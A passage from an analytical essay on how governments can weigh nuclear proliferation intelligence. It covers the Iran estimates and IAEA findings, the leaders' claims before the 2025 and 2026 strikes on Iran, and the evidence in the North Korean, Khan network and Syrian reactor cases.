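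Some of Bush's supporters accused the analysts of the opposite bias. John Bolton, his former ambassador to the United Nations, said that if they had meant the estimate's first sentence to discourage a more forceful policy, they had exceeded their role. Others blamed Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the lead official on the estimate. The CIA director, Michael Hayden, replied that he had kept both men in his office for several afternoons and told them to prove their conclusion, and that they had done so.

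The evidence fits poorly with the claim that the analysts wanted to prevent a war. They stated with high confidence that Iran had run a secret weapons programme, which Iran denied, and their superiors voted to keep the text from the public. They opened with the programme's halt partly because new rules required them to draw attention to a changed judgement. But they knew that Congress would read the text and that it might leak. Treverton thinks Bolton's complaint "overheated but not wrong", because the analysts should have foreseen how people would read the opening sentence. Their failure to do so is evidence of carelessness about readers, but it falls well short of showing a plan to influence policy.

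Outsiders could not check the reasoning behind the finding. In *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2008) complained that the government had released the judgements without the evidence. Senior intelligence officials repeated the main conclusions until at least 2012, but this shows only that the agencies had not changed their minds.

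The evidence for why Iran halted the work was weaker than the evidence that it had done so. The analysts had high confidence that Iran stopped mainly because the exposure of its secret nuclear work had brought international scrutiny and pressure. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that the American invasion of Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders into stopping. The IAEA later published intelligence that fits his explanation better, since it attributed the halt to concern about the security situation in Iraq and neighbouring countries. A government deciding between sanctions and military threats would have drawn different lessons from the two explanations.

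### The "alleged studies"

The best-established accusations against Iran did not depend on secret papers. In 2003 and 2004 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had for years used undeclared nuclear material in experiments, including some on enrichment, and Iran admitted much of this. These findings did not establish that Iran had also been designing a bomb, and in November 2003 the IAEA said it had no evidence that the undeclared work was connected to one.

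In 2005 the IAEA learned of documents that one of its member states had obtained. The agency called them the "alleged studies" and did not name the state. They ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings, all in electronic form. They described three lines of work: a process for making a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives, and the redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new round payload.

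The IAEA showed Iran some of this material in early 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment in which it confirmed the names of some people, places and organizations but called the documents forgeries. It argued that electronic files were easy to fabricate. But it agreed that the work described would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if the information were true. So the two sides disagreed mostly about whether the documents were genuine, and much less about what they meant.

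The IAEA (2011) published its fullest account of the evidence that November, in an annex to a regular report on Iran. It had asked the state that supplied the documents about that state's forensic tests and underlying sources, and it judged the collection too large and technically complex to be a likely forgery. Its judgment deserved some weight, because IAEA experts had recognized the forged Niger documents at once. But an intelligence service has far more resources than whoever forged those documents, and complexity is weaker evidence of authenticity than an original with a traceable history.

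The IAEA also had information from more than ten member states, along with its own satellite pictures, interviews and inspections. It described all this as "a wide variety of independent sources" and found it credible overall. But according to the annex, most of the details about Iran's main weapons project, the AMAD Plan, came from the alleged studies. Intelligence services share reports, so ten governments may have had far fewer than ten original sources. Readers could not check this because the IAEA did not name the governments.

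In 2011 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a bomb under a "structured programme" before the end of 2003. It also concluded that some of the work had continued afterwards and that some might still be going on, but admitted that it knew less about the later period.

### What the IAEA could confirm by 2015

Iran and six powers agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Alongside that deal, Iran promised to answer the IAEA's old questions by the end of the year. The agency's final assessment, dated 2 December 2015, has different conclusions for different periods:

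- **Before the end of 2003:** Iran carried out a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear bomb, as a coordinated effort.
- **From 2004 to 2009:** Some activities took place, including computer modelling of a bomb between 2005 and 2009, but they were not part of a coordinated effort.
- **After 2009:** The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities.

It also concluded that the work had never gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. It found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with this work. That is weaker than a finding that no material was diverted, especially as Iran had stopped applying the additional protocol in 2006.

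The assessment allows a reader to separate what inspectors checked from what other governments had told them:

| Allegation | Main source | What the IAEA checked |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had instructions for shaping uranium into bomb parts | A document that Iran admitted receiving from a smuggling network | Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical document, but the IAEA found no work based on it |
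| A foreign weapons expert helped with explosives | Member states and the IAEA's own inquiries | It met him and confirmed his stay; Iran said he was there to make tiny diamonds |
| Iran installed an explosives chamber at the Parchin military base | Member states | Satellite pictures supported the presence of a large cylinder in 2000; it was not in the building in 2015 |
| Iran modelled a bomb on computers | Member states | Some wording and figures resembled published Iranian papers |
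| Engineers adapted a missile to carry a bomb | Alleged studies | Two workshops named in the papers existed and matched the descriptions |
| Iran worked on a firing system for that warhead | Alleged studies | It received nothing new after 2011 |

Some of these checks are weaker evidence than they appear. The workshops show that whoever wrote the documents knew Iranian industry, but a skilled forger might have known it too. The resemblance between the secret modelling studies and published papers could mean that the same researchers produced both, or that someone copied the papers to make a forgery look real. The IAEA judged that Iran had done the modelling, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented.

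The inspectors had better evidence at Parchin. Iran said it had always used a building there to store chemicals for making explosives. Iranian technicians took samples from the building in September 2015 while the IAEA monitored them, and the agency's analysis found no trace of explosives or the chemicals used to make them. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Since the IAEA first asked to visit in 2012, Iran had replaced parts of the building and scraped the ground around it, which the agency said seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

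Independent checking also weakened some of the accusations. In 2011 the IAEA measured a shortfall of 19.8 kilograms in a stock of uranium material at a Tehran laboratory, which raised the question of whether some had gone to the weapons project. When it re-evaluated the shortfall in 2014, it found that the amount of uranium involved was within the margin of error. It also judged the green salt process technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. The IAEA would probably not have published these findings if it had only been repeating the claims it was given.

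### What the archive seized in 2018 changed

On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken part of a secret nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The material came to about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files. Netanyahu opposed the 2015 deal, which the United States left eight days after his announcement. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 conclusions.

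Harvard researchers went to Israel in January 2019 to see a selection of the material. Their report, *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), concluded that Iran's leaders had approved a plan to build five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. By late 2003 Iran had completed a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it, though it had hardly any centrifuges running to enrich the uranium. In their view, the IAEA's statement that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility studies "was not correct".

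The archive supports the American finding that the main programme stopped in late 2003, but it also contains records of meetings at which the programme's managers planned to continue some research, part of it openly under civilian pretexts and the rest in secret. If the records are genuine, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council were right to doubt that everything had stopped, and the IAEA was wrong to call the later work uncoordinated. The documents mostly end in the mid-2000s, so they are not evidence that Iran was building a bomb in 2018.

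The researchers acknowledged that Israeli officials chose the documents, that nobody in the group read Farsi or specialized in authentication, and that they could not tell whether the rest of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favour. They still thought the archive was real, partly because it fitted the public record so well. That fit is only limited evidence, since a forger would have read the public record too. Iran said it was absurd to think it would leave such papers in "some random warehouse". *The Iranian Nuclear Archive* (2019), a memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and another Washington institute, treated the archive as authentic and described a "rapidly advancing" weapons effort in the early 2000s. But it relied on the same Israeli material, so it did little to show that the material was genuine.

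Samples taken in Iran provided better confirmation. Israeli officials had told the Harvard group that the archive revealed undeclared uranium in Iran, but had not shown them the evidence. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors took samples at three undeclared places and found particles of processed uranium at each, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. All three are strong critics of Iran, but Iran does not deny that the particles were there. Its diplomats blamed sabotage in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Permanent Mission of Iran, 2025).

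### Counting one source once

The same Iranian diplomats complained that the IAEA's main conclusions about these sites were "entirely derived" from Israeli documents. The complaint is wrong about the particles, which inspectors found themselves, but it is partly fair where the IAEA had nothing to measure. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Iran had removed the buildings and soil before inspectors arrived in 2004, and they could not take useful samples. The IAEA nevertheless concluded in 2025 that Iran had made neutron sources for a bomb there in 2003. Iran said it had seen no document to support this. Iran was partly to blame for the lack of independent evidence, but a government assessing the claims should still treat that conclusion as less certain than the presence of uranium at the other three sites.

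To avoid double counting, a government can record who first obtained the evidence for each finding and group findings that share an origin. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a set of documents is forged. If three bodies had obtained different sets, each with an independent 20% risk of forgery, the chance that all three were forged would be under 1%. If all three bodies rely on the same set, the chance is still 20%. An expert review by one of them is a second opinion on the same evidence, though it may lower the risk because it can expose a forgery.

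Governments making a claim have an incentive to present their own evidence as independent confirmation. After the IAEA published its annex in 2011, American diplomats told its board in the *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards* that "the IAEA's answer is clear". To the extent that the annex contained American intelligence, they were citing their own information with the IAEA's endorsement. The same problem affects the evidence that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003. The IAEA's account of an order to stop work came from member states, so it may rest on the same intelligence as the American estimate of 2007. A government that doesn't know the source should not treat the two as independent confirmation.

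A tip from a state with a stake in the dispute can still lead to independent evidence. Member states told the IAEA about the chamber at Parchin, but a commercial satellite had photographed the site in 2000, years before the dispute began. The tip then matters much less, because anyone can examine the picture.

It also helps to set aside all the disputed papers and see what evidence remains. At the end of 2015, a government would still have known that Iran had hidden nuclear material and enrichment plants, had hosted a foreign weapons expert, and had given an account of the building at Parchin that the samples did not support. These facts were enough to justify demanding wider inspections, but not to establish that Iran had designed a warhead for its missiles, because nearly all the evidence for that came from the alleged studies.

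## Comparing what analysts assess with what leaders say, as before the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. Both times President Trump described a more immediate nuclear danger than his own intelligence agencies had. Other governments could see this from public documents alone, by comparing what the analysts had written with what the leaders said.

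### The claims of June 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, who as director of national intelligence oversaw all the US intelligence agencies, gave the Senate their joint view on 25 March 2025 (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She said that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians who wanted a bomb had probably grown bolder.

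| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | US agencies | Iran is not building a weapon |
| 31 May | IAEA | There are "no credible indications" of a current, undeclared weapons programme, but the uranium stock is a serious concern |
| 13 June, as Israel attacked | Israeli prime minister Netanyahu | Iran has taken steps towards a weapon and could have one in a year or a few months |
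| 17 June | Trump | Iran was "very close" to having a weapon |
| 20 June | Gabbard | Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to |
| 21 June, after US strikes | Trump | Iran's main enrichment plants are "obliterated" |

Trump's "very close" could mean close to having the material for a bomb or close to having the bomb itself. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the general commanding US forces in the Middle East estimated that it would need about a week to enrich enough of this to 90% for a first bomb. Experts quoted in FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* accepted that figure, but thought Iran would then need several months, and perhaps more than a year, to make a weapon.

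An official in Gabbard's office used this ambiguity to argue that her statement and Trump's were "congruent". But when reporters reminded Trump of her testimony, he replied, "I don't care what she said", and on 20 June he said that his intelligence agencies were wrong.

Netanyahu (2025) contradicted the American assessment more directly by saying Iran had begun turning its uranium into a weapon in recent months. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*, an opinion essay, argued that either Western agencies had missed a major advance or leaders had bent the intelligence to justify a war. Just Security's *Why War?* suggests a third possibility, that Israeli and American analysts saw the same information but judged Iran's intentions differently. Iran's allied militias had suffered heavy losses, and Israel thought this made Iran want a bomb more urgently. Israel was not quite alone,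 since Austria's intelligence service had called Iran's weapons work "well advanced" in May.

Israel shared its assessment with Trump on 4 February, seven weeks before Gabbard testified. US analysts had presumably seen it by then and kept their own conclusion. Israel may have learned more in the spring, and Vice President JD Vance said in June that "a lot has changed" since the testimony. Other governments could have asked him what had changed.

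Gabbard gave a new timescale on 20 June, after Trump had publicly dismissed her testimony. She cited American intelligence without describing it, and the timescale still applied only if Iran decided to build a weapon. The change could have come from new information or from pressure by the president.

Trump said in an address, transcribed by the Miller Center, that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. A leaked early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that the bombing had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. The agency had low confidence in this estimate, and American and Israeli officials soon reported much greater damage. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Trump was therefore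 roughly right about the plants, but "obliterated" did not describe the whole nuclear danger, because nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to the uranium.

### "Two weeks" from a bomb in 2026

In *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion*, Netanyahu (2025) announced on 24 June 2025 that Israel had removed the threat of nuclear annihilation. Eight months later Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports that on 4 March 2026, four days after the new war began, Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not struck.

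IAEA head Rafael Grossi had said the day before that he had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". His statement was weaker evidence than the IAEA's similar finding of May 2025, because Iran had since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. But the two-week figure was implausible anyway. Experts thought Iran would need months to make a weapon even when its plants were running, and bombing them is unlikely to have shortened that time.

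The US agencies' own view became public two weeks later, in three versions:

| Text | What it says about Iran before the 2026 war |
|---|---|
| Annual threat assessment, using information up to 14 March | Iran was "intending to try to recover from the devastation of its nuclear infrastructure" |
| Gabbard's written testimony for 18 March | The 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme, and there had been "no efforts" to rebuild it |
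| Gabbard's spoken testimony, 18 March | Iran "was trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure |

Gabbard's written statement (2026) added that cement now sealed the entrances to the bombed underground sites, and that the agencies were watching for early signs of whether Iran's leaders would authorize a weapons programme. This suggests that the agencies knew of no such decision. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026) omits all of this. When Senator Mark Warner asked why, she said that time was running short and she had skipped some portions.

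Lack of time explains a cut but not the new sentence she read out instead. That sentence closely follows the annual assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), but it changes Iran "intending to try" to Iran "trying", which sounds more urgent. The spoken and written versions can both be true, since a country might repair other nuclear facilities without rebuilding its enrichment plants. But someone who heard only the speech would not have learned that the agencies had seen no attempt to restore enrichment, the part of the programme that mattered most for a bomb. Zeale reported that Gabbard, questioned later in the hearing by Senator Jon Ossoff, confirmed that the omitted passage was the agencies' assessment.

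A government can use the same method on any risk claim. It should first read the written assessment and list the main judgements with their qualifications, then go through the speech and mark anything the leader left out or stated more strongly. A reader who starts with the speech is less likely to notice an omission.

The comparison depends on having a recent assessment. When the war began in February 2026, the latest annual assessment was almost a year old and predated the first round of bombing. A government that Washington asked for support then could have requested a current assessment in writing. The comparison also shows only whether leaders went further than their analysts, who can themselves be wrong, as they were in their 2002 written estimate on Iraq.

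### Who decides what is imminent?

Ossoff also asked Gabbard whether the agencies had assessed that Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat". She answered that only the president could determine that. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had similarly argued that voters had entrusted such judgements to the president.

Specialists interviewed for *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?* (Jacobson, 2026) mostly disagreed with Gabbard. Stephen Marrin, who directs a university programme in intelligence analysis, said the agencies were "absolutely" responsible for judging how serious and imminent a threat is. Mark Chandler, who teaches intelligence studies, said the agencies should never suggest policy but have a duty to warn. In the foreword to their 2026 assessment, the agencies describe early warning as a critical part of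 their work.

The dispute is partly about what "imminent" means. Someone who calls a threat imminent is estimating how soon it could arrive and how likely it is, and also judging that waiting longer would be too risky. Analysts can make the estimate, but how much risk to accept is a political choice.

Suppose analysts think Iran would need six months to build a bomb after its leader gave the order, and that they have a 90% chance of detecting the order in time. Two presidents could accept both estimates and still respond differently. One might continue negotiating, while the other might find a 10% chance of missing the order intolerable and call the threat imminent. Calling it "imminent" also matters legally, because many governments accept a first strike in self-defence only if an attack is imminent.

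A government that hears the word should therefore ask for the estimate behind it. Representative Jimmy Gomez tried this the next day by asking Gabbard whether Iran had been weeks or months from a weapon. She declined to answer that too, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026). Her argument about the president's authority does not apply to that question, which is purely factual.

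It should also ask what exactly is imminent. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, testified that Iran had posed an "immediate threat", citing its growing missile force among other things. Leavitt said that Trump had strong evidence that Iran was going to attack first. Either claim could be true even if Iran was years from a nuclear weapon, so neither supports the claim about two weeks. Joe Kent, the government's senior counterterrorism official, resigned the day before the Senate hearing and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

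### The case for striking without certainty

A better argument for the strikes rests on Iran's enrichment programme rather than on the two-week figure. By June 2025 Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for as many as ten bombs, if it enriched the material further. The British, French and German foreign ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief said that the programme went far beyond "any credible civilian purpose".

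Iran had also failed to explain nuclear material that inspectors had found at undeclared places. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. The Embassy of Israel quoted the board's statement that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material. This failure to verify is a good reason for alarm, but it is not a finding that Iran had diverted any.

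Ratcliffe thought it mattered little that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. He compared Iran to a football team that had advanced 99 yards and was one yard from scoring, and said nobody would doubt that such a team meant to score. If the last steps are short and easy to hide, a government that waits for proof of an order may get it too late. The worry was reasonable, since the United States had underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress in 1990. But a country can also stop just short of a bomb on purpose, to gain bargaining power or to keep the option of building one without facing the consequences of doing so.

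This argument justifies acting on a possibility. A leader who relies on it should say that Iran might build a bomb before anyone notices, not that it is about to have one. Other governments could then compare bombing with alternatives such as inspections and negotiation.

The argument was weaker in February 2026. The agencies thought Iran still intended to restore enrichment, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported from the hearing, but they had seen no attempt to do so. Iran's uranium stock remained a danger, but with its known plants out of action, Iran probably needed longer to make a bomb than in June 2025.

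Attacking could also increase the danger. Before the war, Gabbard privately warned Trump that killing Khamenei might bring to power a government keener on nuclear weapons, according to unnamed sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*. An Israeli strike killed Khamenei on the first day, and his son Mojtaba, whom US agencies considered more hardline, succeeded him. In March, Gabbard agreed that Washington was less certain of Iranian leaders' intentions than it had been 60 days earlier.

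### What the strikes did to inspection

Before June 2025 the IAEA could measure Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it should verify every month under its guidelines. As of November 2026 it had not verified the stock for 17 months. Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

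Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. Its envoy to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to admit them.

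Iran is responsible for keeping the inspectors out, but the attacks gave it a reason to. Its refusal, like Iraq's obstruction, is ambiguous evidence, because a government that expects more bombing would want to hide its uranium whether or not it planned to build a weapon.

Without inspections, other governments now depend more on the claimants' own intelligence. In March 2026 Gabbard said the agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where the uranium was, but she would give details only in a closed session. Foreign governments have no independent measurement to compare with that statement.

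The attacks also prevented an inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Before supporting military action, a government can ask which inspections are already scheduled and whether the attack could wait for them.

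## Counting the accusations that proved correct in North Korea, Syria and the Khan network

The false claims about Iraq are easier to remember than the accusations that proved correct. A government that remembered only Iraq would have dismissed American warnings about North Korea's uranium and Syria's reactor, and been wrong both times. A government deciding how far to trust a claimant has to count the correct accusations as well as the false ones and compare the evidence behind them.

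### The plutonium that North Korea did not declare

Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms in a reactor's uranium fuel. A chemical process called reprocessing extracts it from the used fuel and leaves radioactive waste. In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and said it had reprocessed fuel from its Yongbyon reactor only once, in 1990, and had obtained a small quantity of plutonium.

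Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and americium builds up in plutonium after separation, which helps inspectors date the reprocessing. The analysis showed that the samples could not have come from the same batch. Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, told members of the Security Council that the two were "like two gloves which don't match", according to an IAEA statement (1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere, and North Korea had probably reprocessed fuel several times. The analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms were missing.

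According to a United Nations account, American satellite pictures then showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste. Inspectors had entered one in September 1992 and seen a single storey with military equipment, but pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, the North Koreans had covered a probable waste store with earth and planted trees.

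North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples there. It said the sites were military and, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. But the agency already had doubts from its own samples before it saw the pictures, so inspectors used the American information mainly to decide where to look. They also did not accept every suspicion. They visited one other site that September and concluded that it was not nuclear.

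In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations. No outsider has established how much plutonium was missing. Later that year American intelligence agencies estimated that North Korea probably already had one or two bombs, which went far beyond what the samples could show. North Korea's first bomb test, in 2006, does not confirm that estimate, because the country had reprocessed more fuel by then.

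### The uranium charge of 2002

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for energy aid. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted this, which North Korea denied. The US government also forecast that North Korea might be making one or two uranium bombs a year by the middle of the decade.

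The failure to find weapons in Iraq made this charge hard to believe. The Carnegie Endowment reported that by January 2004 even close American allies in East Asia were openly doubting it. In *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005), Harrison accused the Bush administration of distorting the evidence. In *Crafting Intelligence* (2005), he pointed out that it was already mid-decade and nobody in Washington was mentioning the uranium bombs any more.

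American officials then softened the charge. In early 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the chief intelligence officer for North Korea, told Congress that there was "high confidence" that North Korea had bought materials suitable for a large enrichment programme, but only "mid-confidence" that the programme existed, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said that Washington did not know how far the North Koreans had got. Newspapers took this to mean that the original intelligence might have been flawed. *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, noted that other reporters had raised the same doubts in 2003 and 2005.

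On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed a new enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a modern facility at the site where North Korea made its reactor fuel. Hecker had long believed that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but he wrote for the American Physical Society that he was "stunned" by the 2,000 centrifuges and the control room. North Korea had announced the project the year before, but an official told him "No one believed us", according to the slides of his talk *Return trip to North Korea* (Hecker, 2010).

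The visit did not show what North Korea had in 2002. But foreign monitors had worked at Yongbyon until April 2009, so North Korea had equipped the hall in about a year and a half. It could hardly have done that without years of earlier work elsewhere. The Americans had therefore been right about the purchases and almost certainly about the programme. There is still no public evidence for the forecast of bombs by mid-decade. The softer wording of 2007 was not a retraction, because DeTrani never withdrew the claim about the purchases.

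The response to the charge should be judged separately from the charge itself. The United States stopped its deliveries of fuel oil, and North Korea left the treaty and resumed making plutonium, as the Arms Control Association's *NK Continues Denial of Enrichment Program* recounts. Plutonium was a faster route to the bomb than the slow and uncertain one Washington had acted against. A government can accept that a danger is real and still refuse to support the proposed measure.

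### How the Khan network came to light

North Korea's centrifuges can be traced to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took centrifuge designs in the 1970s from a company in the Netherlands where he worked. He went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology abroad. His ring supplied both Iran and North Korea with designs, parts and complete centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*.

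Khan provided the ring's centrifuge designs, and workshops in countries such as Malaysia and Turkey each made some of the parts. Traders in Dubai collected the parts and shipped them on with misleading paperwork. Few suppliers exported anything that looked like a centrifuge plant, so customs officers in any one country had little reason to stop the shipments.

In October 2002, American newspapers reported that Pakistan had helped North Korea enrich uranium, and Pakistan denied it. A year later, American and British intelligence tracked a cargo from Malaysia through Dubai to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner agreed to divert the ship to an Italian port, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts.

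Libya began secret negotiations with Britain and the United States in March 2003 and announced that December that it would give up its nuclear programme. It handed over centrifuge equipment and drawings of a bomb, and IAEA inspectors checked its account of where they came from. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without his government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him.

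The confession is the weakest part of this evidence. Khan was under pressure from a government that had strong reason to blame one man, and he later retracted the confession. But the cargo and Libya's admissions do not depend on his word. Musharraf also wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent centrifuges to North Korea, an embarrassing admission for a Pakistani president. There is no longer serious doubt that the trade took place, though how much Pakistan's generals knew is still disputed.

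### The reactor at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel said nothing publicly about the target, and Syria denied that it was nuclear. American officials waited until April 2008 to give their account because, they said, they had feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. They also admitted they now hoped the disclosure would help in talks with North Korea and add to the pressure on Iran and Syria.

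So the timing was political, but the evidence was much better than it had been for Iraq. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials said they had noticed contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians by 2001, and had heard in 2005 of a joint project in the region. Satellite searches found a plain building with no visible sign of a reactor. In the spring of 2007, the officials obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. These showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and a pattern of fuel tubes like those at Yongbyon.

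The officials would not say who had taken the photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) cites reporting that Israeli agents copied them in Vienna from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. If so, the photographs came from a single source with an obvious interest. But analysts had compared every window, door and hole in the walls with satellite pictures. When Syria demolished the ruins, the concrete structures it exposed also matched the photographs.

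The officials stated how sure they were of each part of the claim:

| Part of the claim | Confidence in 2008 | What is known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Inspectors have found its fuel and uncovered its cooling system |
| North Korea and Syria cooperated on nuclear matters | High | The IAEA has not been asked to investigate further |
| North Korea helped to build this reactor | Medium before the strike, higher after it | Same |
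| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | The design suited weapons, but nobody has shown a weapons programme |

The officials did believe the last part, since they could see no other use for the reactor. But their confidence was low because they had found neither work on a weapon nor a plant to extract the plutonium. When reporters pressed them, one official agreed that the project made no sense without such a plant, and the officials could not say where the fuel would have come from. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. That was what the analysts believed, but the phrase did not show how little physical evidence they had.

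Until then, outsiders had seen almost nothing. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) includes the line "Well, finally, some evidence".

IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared it, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) calls this improbable, given the shape and spread of the particles. The agency also studied the pumps on the river. Syria said they served a civilian water-treatment plant, but before the bombing they were connected to the destroyed building, and Syria connected them to the treatment plant only afterwards.

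The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. A month earlier, after a news story quoted its head as saying that the site had been a reactor, the IAEA (2011) had publicly denied reaching a definite conclusion. It also complained that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could inspect the site.

The matter stayed there until Bashar al-Assad's government began to collapse. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that inspectors took samples in 2024 at three places linked to the reactor and found many particles of processed uranium at one of them. Assad fell in December 2024. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the new government told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material on 17 July 2026. Inspectors had to break through walls to reach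 it.

In a confidential report of 1 September, the IAEA described the discovery of about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The agency also said that Syria had made the fuel itself. It found that the newly excavated cooling system was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" (Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The new government gains from exposing its predecessor, but it could hardly have faked 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The IAEA's board closed the case without objection on 9 September (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*).

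The missing fuel had been in Syria, behind a wall, though in 2008 a sceptic could fairly have counted its absence against the American claim. The reactor's purpose is still less certain than its existence. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said that the reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons but that "intentions cannot be judged" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). An American research institute quoted in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) complained that the plans for extracting plutonium and the extent of North Korea's help remain unclear.

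### Accusations that failed a check

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and suspected it would hold a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. After months of bargaining, North Korea let in an American team, which in May 1999 found a large, empty set of tunnels whose layout suited neither purpose. North Korea had had time to remove equipment but could not easily have changed the shape of the tunnels. The State Department published the result, although it was awkward for the agencies that had raised the alarm.

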